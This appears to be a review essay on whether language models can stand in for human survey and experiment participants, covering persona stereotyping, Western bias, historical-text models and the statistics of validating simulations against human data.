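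Both reference texts come from GPT-4, so the score measures how much the persona dominates a text, but not whether real members of the group would write differently. The score can also miss stereotypes. The simulated women had low scores, yet one of the posts GPT-4 wrote as a woman, when no topic was set, praised a new vacuum cleaner.

The label can even outweigh an opinion stated in the prompt. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, gave seven models personas that combined a demographic label with an opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. The models wrote statements from each persona's point of view, and GPT-4, whose judgments agreed closely with those of human raters, judged whether each statement supported the stated opinion. On political topics, 92.5% of statements supported the opinion when it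 was typical of the group, but only 75.9% did when it was unusual. The difference was smaller for race and gender, and averaged 9.7 percentage points overall.

In survey data that Liu, Diab and Fried analyzed, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side. A campaign looking for persuadable voters would want to know about these people.

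### Four likely causes

Each of the likely causes suggests a remedy, and how well the remedy works is some evidence about the cause.

**Training text rarely says who wrote it.** Text that contains the words "a blind person" is often written by someone describing blind people. Wang and colleagues argue that this teaches a model how outsiders describe a group. White Americans, for instance, seldom mention being White, so much of the text that does mention it comes from other people. If this explanation is right, a cue that often accompanies a person's own writing, such as a name, should work better than a label. The researchers therefore replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers of simulated Black men and women often moved closer to those of real Black men and women but didn't fully match them, and names made less difference for White personas. This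 fits the explanation, but nobody has traced the answers back to the training text. Names also can't identify non-binary people or people with impaired vision, whom the models misportrayed most consistently.

**The prompt makes identity salient.** People answering a survey aren't told to answer as a Catholic or a woman, and most questions don't bring either to mind. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested how much models rely on demographic labels by giving them the wrong ones. It used two US surveys, a Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality and a survey on national identity. Eleven open models received eight of one respondent's earlier answers with the demographic profile of a randomly chosen person, then predicted the respondent's answer to another question.

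In the Pew survey, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside retirement accounts than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's predictions, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped people by the false income in the prompt, and two points when they grouped them by their real income. Any predictor that uses income would follow a false one to some extent, including the ordinary statistical model the researchers tested for comparison. But the statistical model relied more on people's earlier answers, and it reproduced 27% of the survey's real group differences despite the false profiles, compared with 12% for the typical language model.

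One remedy is to give the model a specific topic, so that it has more to write about than the demographic label. Cheng and colleagues found less caricature with specific topics, such as overcoming a fear of driving, than with general ones such as cars. Another remedy is to replace the demographic label. Wang and colleagues tried personality types, star signs and short invented biographies, which produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic labels did. But they compared these answers only with those from other prompts, not with people's. Prompts based on star signs may be fine for brainstorming, but they won't show how opinions vary within a real group, such as women.

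**Training may reward the most likely answer.** Pre-training penalizes a model least when its probabilities match the proportions in its training text. This contradicts the strongest form of Wang and colleagues' argument that pre-training favors common answers over rare ones and so erases variety. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If 70% of texts continue with "yes" and 30% with "no", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.95 has an average penalty of 0.93. Pre-training can still lose variety if people with unusual views write little, or if their texts don't show which group they belong to.

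Rare answers do disappear from simulated samples. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that, with two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, doesn't necessarily solve this. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, it wrote nonsense. Its answers contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's, but still had less variety of meaning.

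**Post-training narrows the answers.** Unlike pre-training, training only to maximize raters' scores would lead a model to give the same reply every time, even if raters only slightly prefer it. According to Cheng and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and others, 2023) found that some instruction-tuned models tend to give the most common answer.

The most controlled evidence comes from Liu, Diab and Fried's comparison of two versions of the Tülu 2 models. Both versions started from the same base model and learned from example replies, but one also learned from pairs of better and worse replies. This extra training reduced the variety of meaning in the models' statements by 11% for the large model and 17% for the small one. It also made the models better at expressing the opinion in the prompt, so developers who skip it would lose that improvement.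 GPT-3.5's statements were much less varied still, but GPT-3.5 differs from the Tülu models in too many other ways to attribute the difference to post-training alone.

All of these models had some post-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety their base models had, though *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* found that base models had more. Removing moralizing replies from post-training isn't enough to restore variety. One of the small models Wang and colleagues tested was an "uncensored" model trained without those replies, and it was also flat.

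### Are the gaps between groups too wide or too narrow?

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that simulations greatly exaggerate the differences between groups. They gave four models the demographics of real people from a US survey and a 63-country survey. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulations, they explained up to 67%. Wang, Shan and Ku found that simulated groups are too much alike. (They call this flattening as well, but it concerns differences between groups, not within them.)

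| | Chen and colleagues | Wang, Shan and Ku |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knew about each person | Demographics, with party and ideology in the US survey | Demographics without party or ideology, plus eight earlier answers |
| Which group differences counted | All, including those close to zero | Only clear differences of at least five points |
| Typical simulated gap, relative to the human gap | 1.3 to 4.7 times as large, depending on the model and survey | About a fifth as large |

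The choice of comparisons probably explains part of the contradiction. If two groups hardly differ, a simulation has far more room to exaggerate the gap than to shrink it. Chen and colleagues included such cases, while Wang, Shan and Ku left them out. A model could therefore exaggerate small gaps and shrink large ones, and each study would mostly detect one of these effects.

Chance may also have widened the gaps that Chen and colleagues measured, because they compared the highest and lowest groups and simulated only about 100 people per question. An even split among seven political categories would leave about 14 people in each. Even if the true value were 50% in every category, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 36 points by chance. The human figures come from the full surveys and have far less random error. Still, chance can't explain the result on banks, or the result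 on a question about government responsibility, where education made a difference of less than five points among people and 74 points in the simulation.

Party and ideology probably matter too, since much text connects them with opinions. Pew's digital twins, whose prompts included extensive political information, also exaggerated many group differences. But Chen and colleagues also found wide gaps in the 63-country survey, whose prompts didn't mention politics. The eight earlier answers are a less likely explanation, because the models that Wang, Shan and Ku tested reproduced about 40% of the real group differences on the Pew survey without them, almost the same share as with them.

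Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that their gaps might have been larger if they had drawn one answer per person instead of averaging the probabilities. But Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which both methods give the same group percentages on average, so the choice of method can't explain much of the difference between the two studies either. The choice of models can't explain all of it, because both studies included Llama 3.1 8B.

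Flattening also depends on the type of question. On the Pew survey, the typical model reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. Models sometimes reversed a difference in attitudes. Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models had atheists saying so more often. A plausible explanation is that people's income affects whether they own stocks in much the way one would guess, whereas their religion is a poor guide to what they think about pensions.

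Neither a larger model nor a different question format reliably fixes these errors. Wang, Shan and Ku found that larger models reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the group differences on the Pew survey than smaller models from the same family. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Asking models for the probability of each answer made the overall percentages much more accurate, but demographics still explained too much of the variation.

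Differences between people can also shrink when no label marks them. Liang Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, gave a model the first part of real sales conversations and had it write the customer's next message. The simulated messages showed about the right amount of interest for customers who eventually bought but too much for those who didn't, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Telling the model that the customer might be bored or impatient made its messages less eager on average but barely improved the contrast, because it also made the simulated buyers less interested than the real ones.

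## Can models stand in for non-Western, non-English-speaking or past populations?

Language models generally imitate people in rich Western countries better than people elsewhere, and for most past populations nobody can measure how accurate the imitation is. Yet these are often the populations researchers most want to simulate, because surveying them is expensive or impossible.

### Who is missing from the training text

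WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the populations that psychologists have mostly studied. People in these populations tend to be more individualistic than most of the world, more trusting of strangers and less respectful of authority. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue that training text also overrepresents WEIRD populations. People elsewhere are less likely to be literate, to use the internet, or to publish text that AI companies can easily collect. An online survey would miss many of them for the same reasons.

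In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) cite a 2023 estimate that more than half of online content is in English and less than 5% is in German. They treat Germany as a middle case and expect simulations to do worse for societies that appear even less in the training text than Germany does.

### What a model answers when nobody tells it whom to imitate

Atari and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, without giving it a persona, and collected 1,000 answers to each. The survey covers subjects such as family, religion, trust and politics, and their data included 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they calculated how strongly the model's average answers correlated with the human ones. They then compared these correlations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations.

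The model's answers were generally less similar to people's in nations that were culturally further from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in similarity. In a separate analysis, the model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

The bias affects how the model groups things as well as its opinions. The same team asked it which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD populations more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

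Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, got a similar result for a model from Anthropic. They built GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center's international surveys, with the answers people gave in each country. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

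A model's answers can be closer to Americans' than to any other population's and still misrepresent Americans badly. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35%. In the human surveys, 41% of Americans chose it, as did 49% of people in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

These two tests measured the models' default answers, so they don't show how well a model can imitate an Ethiopian when asked to. The defaults still matter because a persona prompt leaves most of a person's life and opinions for the model to fill in.

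### The country, the language and the culture of the text

A researcher who wants to simulate Russian participants could name Russia in the prompt, ask the questions in Russian, or use a model trained on more text by Russians. These methods affect the model in different ways, though people sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

Naming the country tells the model whom to imitate. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a certain country would respond, the answers generally moved towards that country's. But they could also move too far, as they did on a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable:

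| | "Morally unacceptable" |
|---|---|
| Russians | about 31% |
| Americans | about 31% |
| Model, no country named | 0.8% |
| Model, asked how a Russian would answer | 73.9% |

The model's answer was about 30 points too low when the prompt named no country and 43 points too high when it named one. Its explanation caricatured the whole country, citing traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality, even though Russians were no more likely than Americans to disapprove. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on too little text about particular countries to learn more than superficial associations.

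Models can exaggerate moral attitudes in Western countries too. PsyPost describes a test that compared 103,680 model responses with human data on six kinds of moral concern. The models consistently overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Canada. In another test on climate change opinions, giving models a national identity sometimes brought their answers closer to people's, but not consistently across countries or models.

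Translating a question doesn't specify whom the model should imitate. A bilingual American who received a survey in Russian would presumably still give her own opinions. Many languages are also spoken in more than one country, so a question in Spanish could call for an answer from a Mexican or a Spaniard. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and had native speakers check the translations. The model's answers to the Russian questions were still closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians.

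IT Brief Australia reports that Atari's team later repeated its analysis with newer models and Spanish questions and got largely the same results. However, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 14 languages in which models' political leanings varied considerably with the language of the prompt. Translation can therefore change a model's answers without reliably bringing them closer to those of the people who speak the language.

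Neither kind of prompt changes the text the model learned from. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested learned mostly from English text, and most of the people who rated its replies were North Americans. A few of the written principles used in its post-training encouraged it to consider non-US perspectives, but they didn't correct the imbalance. The amount of training on human ratings made little difference to whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This suggests the pre-training text is the main cause, though the evidence comes from a single model.

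A 2025 study tested how prompt language and cultural perspective together affect models' answers, using ten models, 63 questions about values and 11 languages. Both changed the answers, but the answers still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. All ten models showed much the same pattern, wherever their developers were based, so using a model from a Chinese company, for example, doesn't guarantee more accurate simulations of Chinese people.

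Japan's place on that list suggests that the bias isn't simply in favor of the West. Another team found that models also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. Wealth may be part of the explanation. In Atari's data, the model's similarity to a nation's people correlated at 0.85 with the logarithm of income per person and at 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. Rich countries also tend to have more schooling and more published text, so we can't tell from these correlations which factor matters most.

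### Simulated voters outside the United States

Adding demographic details to personas doesn't remove the gap in accuracy between countries. In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang gave ChatGPT the characteristics of World Values Survey respondents. Its simulations were more accurate for Western, English-speaking and developed nations, particularly the United States.

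Von der Heyde and colleagues simulated 1,905 Germans who had reported in an election survey how they voted in 2017. Each persona, written in German, included age, education, income, religiosity, political ideology, any party the person identified with, and views on immigration and inequality. GPT-3.5 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. The election took place well before the model's training data ended, so the data probably included text about the election's context and result.

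Only 46% of the predictions matched the person's vote. This can't be compared directly with the much better results for GPT-3 on American presidential elections, because a choice among six main parties is harder to predict than a choice between two candidates. But the simulation also overestimated the overall shares of the Greens, the Left and non-voters, and underestimated those of the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). It was close for the two largest parties.

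GPT-3.5 relied heavily on the party a person identified with. Only about half of the people who voted for the FDP or AfD identified with those parties, so the model lacked this information for many of them. GPT-3 had a similar weakness with independents in the American elections. In the German survey, people who wanted to limit immigration were less likely to vote Green and more likely to vote AfD, but GPT-3.5 reproduced only the first relationship.

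The personas contained more information about FDP and AfD voters than GPT-3.5 used. Von der Heyde and colleagues fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same facts and compared it with GPT-3.5 using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a method finds most of a party's voters and wrongly includes few others. The statistical model scored above 0.5 for both parties, while GPT-3.5 scored about 0.3. The statistical model had an advantage because it had learned from these respondents' actual votes, but a pollster with survey data could use the same method.

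Votes may also be easier to simulate than opinions. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) simulated vote choice in the United States and Germany, and opinions in the United States and China. The simulated opinions were much less accurate than the simulated votes, whatever the language, country or political system. A good election forecast in another country is therefore weak evidence that the same model can simulate people's views on taxes or marriage there.

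GPT-3.5 is far out of date, but later results don't show that the problem has gone away. *SocioBench* (2025) used more than 480,000 respondent records from over 30 countries, and models matched individual people's answers only 30% to 40% of the time. On the American questions that Park and colleagues used for their digital twins, always giving the most common answer matched people 59.3% of the time. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but 30% to 40% is still low. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, which simulates Czech voters using a survey of 3,880 people, cites a study of European Parliament voting in which demographic prompts performed poorly, and unevenly across countries and languages.

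Even Czech has a large written literature and plenty of news online, so a result for Czechs or Germans doesn't show how a model would do with speakers of a language that people rarely write down. Researchers who use a language model to play an AI system's users in India, Kenya or Nigeria face the same uncertainty. They need local human data to find out how wrong the simulation is, but they had hoped to avoid collecting it.

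### Asking a modern model to imagine the past

The simplest way to simulate someone from the past is to tell a current model to answer as, for example, a London shopkeeper in 1913. But the model was trained on text written after 1913. If asked how likely a European war is, it can answer as if war had not yet broken out, while its portrayal of the period still comes largely from people who knew that it did. He, Lv and colleagues, who study language models in finance, call this lookahead bias.

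Later knowledge also affects how the simulated person writes. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a modern model given examples of prose from a past period still didn't match the period's style. Fine-tuning it on old text produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but people could still tell them from authentic writing. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model may need to be trained on period text from the start.

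Researchers can check a simulated person's style, vocabulary and factual knowledge against surviving documents, but opinions are harder to check. For recent decades, they can use old surveys, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* includes historical periods in its comparisons with the World Values Survey. But a model may have learned the published results. For earlier periods, no comparable surveys exist, because modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well models represent the past, notes that students who ask a model to speak for the past have no easy way to tell an accurate answer from a caricature.

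### Filling the gaps in old surveys

A second method uses the surveys that do exist. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) combines a language model with survey answers to predict missing ones, and distinguishes three kinds of gap. The first is when some people didn't answer a question that others answered in the same year, perhaps because they dropped out or received a different version of the questionnaire. The second is when the survey didn't include a question in a certain year. Kim and Lee call predicting these answers retrodiction. The third and hardest is when a question has never been in the survey.

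Suppose a survey asked people whether they trusted newspapers in 1990, 1994 and 1998. To test retrodiction, a researcher can hide the 1994 answers, have the model predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the real answers. If 60% of people trusted newspapers in 1990 and 50% in 1998, a straight line gives 55% for 1994. The language model is useful for estimating the overall figure only if it beats simple methods like this one.

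A good result for 1994 makes a prediction for 1992 more believable but can't confirm it. If a scandal reduced trust for a few months in 1992, the surveys before and after might not show it. The missing years may also differ systematically from the others. Survey researchers often add a question when its subject becomes controversial, so people likely thought less about the subject in the years when researchers didn't ask about it.

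To test a method for predicting answers to a question nobody has ever asked, a researcher can hide all the answers to a question people have already answered and predict those. But the new question may be harder to predict than the hidden one. Old surveys also can't help with people they left out or periods before they began.

### A model that had never heard of COVID-19

The third method is to use a model whose training text ends before the events under study. OpenAI's GPT-3 is an accidental example, because its training text ended in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used it to examine whether American liberals and conservatives were likely to disagree about masks, vaccines and lockdowns before their political leaders took sides.

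Each prompt began with a strong liberal or conservative introducing themselves. It then explained that there was a pandemic and raised one of 49 issues, such as whether face masks should be mandatory. GPT-3 completed a sentence such as "I believe this is a", and a program measured whether its reply was closer in meaning to "good idea" or "bad idea". The researchers varied the wording of the prompts and collected 179,000 replies.

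The difference between simulated liberals and conservatives was in the same direction as the real one in 84% of cases. That direction wasn't obvious in advance. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threat and contamination, and Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, so someone could reasonably have predicted that conservatives would want the stricter measures.

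The simulation also made some clear mistakes. Simulated conservatives were more likely than simulated liberals to support requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants, the reverse of the actual pattern. Simulated liberals were more favorable than simulated conservatives both to keeping schools open and to closing them.

The issues overlap, which makes the 84% figure less impressive. A model that had learned only that liberals accept more government intervention could correctly predict the answers on mask mandates, vaccine mandates and business closures. The prompts may also have encouraged disagreement, because they called the pandemic one of the biggest political issues and described the other party as a disaster for the country. The comparison covered only the direction of each difference, so it doesn't show whether the simulated differences were the right size.

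Kozlowski and colleagues could check their method on issues that already existed in 2019, such as abortion and gun control. For 35 of 37 questions, most wordings gave the correct partisan difference. But GPT-3's training data probably included a great deal about those disagreements, and it included nothing about COVID-19. The researchers acknowledge that there is no record of what Americans in 2019 would have thought about the virus.

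This makes errors hard to interpret. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that when such a model fails to predict public opinion, the failure may point to a moment when events or leaders changed the course of history. But the model may also have been wrong about people in 2019. A researcher needs independent evidence of the model's accuracy to tell these explanations apart.

### Training only on old text

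*Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models on historical text to study the psychology of past societies. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, the psychologists call the simulated people "faux individuals" whose answers could, in principle, reflect how people thought at the time.

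Several groups have since built such models. A team in Zurich is developing the Ranke-4B family, with cutoff years such as 1913. Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, a post by the team, describes aims that include reconstructing what people believed and forecasting elections. The table shows three others:

| Model | Training text | Amount of text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | English, before 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion |
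| Talkie | English, before 1931 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, before 1918 | 3.1 billion words | 107 million and 349 million |

The parameters are the numbers that developers adjust in training. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, so all of these models are small.

#### Keeping later knowledge out

Later knowledge can enter even a model with a strict cutoff date, because every document has to be dated correctly and a modern introduction to an old novel could reveal a century of later history. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) used a modern language model to sort books by date for its model of Classical Chinese, so any sorting mistakes could have let in later text.

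Post-training could also introduce modern influences, because the easiest way to do it is with help from a modern model. Talkie's developers first used question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, they then used a language model to judge Talkie's replies. If the judge was a modern model, its preferences could have shaped Talkie's answers.

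Developers can test for leakage by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. If its training data stops at 1913, it should assign lower probability to descriptions of events from 1925 than to those from 1905. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports this pattern for TypewriterLM and similar models, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, assigned about the same probability to descriptions from every period. This pattern is good evidence that a cutoff has worked, but a model with no knowledge of the First World War can still give answers that nobody in 1913 would have given.

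#### Too little text from any one year

A cutoff sets the latest date of the training text, but not the earliest. When asked who the current US president was, Talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Another time, it named James Buchanan and gave Abraham Lincoln as his successor, which would make the year about 1860. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* therefore describes Talkie as a mixture of ideas from the 19th and early 20th centuries.

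Developers could train a model only on writing from a single decade, but they would have much less text to work with. Historical text is already scarce, and much of it contains errors introduced when software converted scanned pages to text. A researcher who wants to simulate people in 1930 has to choose between a weaker model of the right period and a stronger one that mixes several generations.

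Small models also make things up. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the larger model continued a phrase about Jews in Galicia, then a province of Austria-Hungary, with what looked like a demographic analysis. It gave a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines later, 82,000 for the whole province. A historian would notice this contradiction but would find an invented attitude much harder to detect.

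#### Whose past it is

The smaller Wieszcz-XIX model continued the same phrase with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. *Wieszcz-XIX* treats such output as evidence that its models learned their sources' prejudices, and argues that removing it would make them less useful to historians. That is reasonable for studying what newspapers printed, but such output doesn't show how many people in Galicia shared the prejudice, and Galicia's Jews would presumably have answered very differently.

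Only some people in any past society could write, fewer published anything, and libraries have kept and scanned only part of what they published. Everyday speech and the views of marginalized people are especially likely to be missing. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) studied how people today respond to a conversation with a model limited to 1930. It warns against treating such a model as a person sampled from a past population.

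Michael Varnum, one of the psychologists behind the original proposal, told Scientific American that researchers might fine-tune the models or weight their answers to account for this bias, though he called it tricky. Weighting can help when a group left only a little text, but it can't recover the opinions of farm laborers who left none. A model answering as one of them has to rely on what landowners, clergymen and novelists wrote about farm laborers, much as modern models describe some groups as outsiders see them.

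Varnum also suggested comparing the models' answers with other historical evidence. Election results are promising because they go back further than opinion polls and include voters who never published anything. However, many adults couldn't vote in 1913, including most women, so even a perfect election forecast would leave out a large part of the population. Court records and household accounts could show how some of those who couldn't vote behaved. There may be no record of how much people trusted strangers or whether they were happy to compare with the simulation.

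## How can anyone know when a simulation can be trusted?

A researcher can find out whether a simulation is right only by comparing it with people. That comparison is impossible for a farm laborer of 1913, and for living people it requires the human data that the researcher hoped to do without. Jessica Hullman pointed out in a 2025 blog post that researchers need this data even when a simulation matches people well, because they can't otherwise find out that it does.

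Checking a simulation can take more people than the study it replaces. Suppose a researcher simulates an experiment that would have needed about 400 people in each group, gets a standardized effect of 0.2, and wants to know whether the human effect is within 0.1 of that. Measuring the human effect with a margin of error of 0.1 takes about 770 people in each group, nearly twice as many as the original experiment would have needed.

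Checking a simulation against human data can still be worth doing if it lets the researcher trust the model in later studies. Simulations therefore reduce the need for human data only if a match in one study is good evidence that the model will match in the next.

### Arguing from one match to the next

Researchers who rely on heuristic validation make an argument with three steps:

1. The model matched people in case A.
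2. Case B resembles case A.
3. So the model will match people in case B.

Hullman and colleagues give the example of a team that tested language models on trust games, in which a player decides how much money to give a stranger who may not return any. The models reproduced the main human effects, and the team argued that researchers could use them to study human trust more broadly. Case B might then be whether patients trust a new hospital.

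The evidence for the first step is often weak. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which simulated people interact with one another, for example on an imitation social network. Fifteen of the studies relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the conversations seemed believable, and another seven relied mainly on them. Some researchers even had a language model judge the simulation, although models tend to favor their own output. (One person classified all 35 studies, so the exact counts are open to question.)

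An objective comparison can also measure the wrong thing. If researchers want to know how a platform's algorithm affects what people share, they need to compare the simulated sharing with real sharing. They would learn very little about sharing by showing that the simulated posts read like real ones.

The second step is harder to defend, because cases that seem alike to people can be very different for a model. A person who does well in a chemistry exam can usually handle other chemistry problems, so it is natural to expect the same of a model. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) collect cases in which such expectations failed. One model could reliably calculate (9/5)*x* + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)*x* + 31. Another defined the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote poems that broke it.

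Current models may well pass both of those tests, but a third example doesn't depend on the model being weak. Researchers trained a model on records of New York taxi rides until it predicted the next turn very accurately. When they reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, it looked nothing like Manhattan. The model had learned to predict ordinary rides without learning the streets, so its accuracy was no reason to trust its predictions when, for example, a road was closed.

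Simulated participants have failed in a similar way. In a classic experiment, the Twin-2K-500 twins stayed with preselected options, as people do, but in a new experiment they did not.

A model that has matched people in 50 varied studies is more likely to match them in the next one than a model that has failed in most of those studies. But the researcher can't put a margin of error on that prediction, and they would need one to report the result as a finding about people.

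### Two conditions for replacing people

Ludwig and colleagues identify two conditions that must hold for a language model's output to replace human measurements. They write mainly about economists who use models to classify text, but treat simulated participants as a version of the same problem. Hullman and colleagues apply the conditions to surveys and experiments.

The first condition is that there is no training leakage. Suppose there are 100 published experiments, and a model's training text covered 40 of them. The model gets the right result for 90% of those 40 and 50% of the other 60, which is 66% overall. A researcher who tests it on famous experiments, all of them in the training text, will measure 90%. A researcher who picks experiments at random will measure about 66%, which is correct for the full list. But the model is right only half the time about experiments that nobody has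 run yet, so neither figure applies to them.

Ludwig and colleagues express this as a formula for the bias. The bias depends on how much more likely a study is to be in the training data if the researcher chose it, and on whether the model does better on studies in its training data. Choosing studies at random removes the bias because the choice is then unrelated to what the developers collected. Testing only on material the developers could not have had, such as confidential records, also removes it.

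The second condition is that the model's errors leave the estimand unchanged. What this requires depends on the estimand. If it is an average, the errors must average zero. If it is the effect of a treatment, the average error must be the same in both groups:

simulated effect = true effect + (average error under treatment − average error under control)

An error that is the same for everybody therefore distorts the average but not the effect. The reverse is also possible, as in this invented experiment on whether a message makes people more willing to donate, on a scale from 0 to 100:

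| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Average error | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Simulation | 48 | 62 | 14 |

The simulation exaggerates the effect by 40%, even though it is off by only two points in each group, which most researchers would consider excellent. Its overall average of 55 is exactly right because the errors average zero.

Simulating more people makes this worse in one respect. If the answers have a standard deviation of 20, the 95% confidence intervals are:

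| Simulated people, half in each group | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 6.2 to 21.8 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 13.9 to 14.1 |

Only the smallest simulation's interval includes the true effect of 10. The larger simulations estimate the model's effect more precisely, but a reader who takes their intervals to describe people will be confident in a wrong answer.

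The same thing happens when researchers compare existing groups, such as supporters of two parties. Hullman and colleagues show that the bias in a regression coefficient is the covariance between the errors and the group variable, divided by the variance of the group variable. With errors of +2 and −2 in two equal groups, the bias is 1 / 0.25 = 4, as before.

A model's errors can easily differ between groups. Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, points out that a model may be more accurate for some types of participants or for scenarios closer to its training text. In an experiment, the treatment itself can cause the difference, as when a higher coffee price leads the model to respond as if the customer were at an airport.

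Building a digital twin of each participant doesn't solve the problem. Hullman and colleagues summarize an analysis by Petyr Perkowski (2025), who assumes that a researcher simulates each twin both with and without the treatment. Errors that are the same in both conditions, such as a twin being too generous in general, then cancel out. But the estimate is wrong if the model also favors one condition, and a twin's record contains no evidence about whether it does.

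### Accurate answers, wrong conclusions

Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2024) that suggests the second condition matters even when a model is accurate. The simulation used yes-or-no labels that were 90% accurate. When the researchers put these labels into a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

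A model that is 90% accurate can still misjudge the difference between two groups. Suppose that 50% of one group and 60% of another support a policy, a gap of 10 points. If the model gets 10% of the answers in each group wrong, its estimate could be anywhere from 40% to 60% for the first group and from 50% to 70% for the second. Depending on which answers are wrong, the simulated gap could be as large as 30 points, or it could be 10 points in the wrong direction.

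Egami's labels describe texts, and human readers mostly agree on how to label them. Survey answers are harder to predict, and simulated participants usually match individual people far less than 90% of the time. Even the twins built from two-hour interviews matched about 69% of people's answers.

Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model can safely replace human measurement for every question and population only if it reproduces that measurement everywhere. This is a much higher standard than any single study needs. They also show that if the errors are limited in size, so is the bias. In the donation example, a researcher who somehow knew that neither group's average was off by more than two points could conclude that the true effect was between 10 and 18, which would be enough to show that the message works.

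Researchers can't easily tell how far to trust a simulation in a study without human participants. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident that the simulation's errors were harmless would no longer need it.

### When the human benchmark is wrong

The human results that researchers use to check a simulation can also be wrong. Suppose a message has a true standardized effect of 0.1, and a human study tests it on 100 people in each group. By chance alone, the study's estimate could easily fall anywhere from −0.18 to 0.38. If one simulation predicted the correct effect of 0.1 and another predicted 0.2, both predictions would be well within that range, so researchers couldn't use this study to tell which simulation was more accurate.

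Selective publication also biases published estimates upward. In a study of that size, an estimated effect must be about 0.28 or more to be statistically significant in the expected direction. If journals publish only such results, every published estimate will be at least nearly three times the true effect. An accurate simulation would then appear to underestimate effects, while one that exaggerates them threefold would appear to match the literature. Hullman and colleagues found that few of the papers they examined considered noise or bias in the human data.

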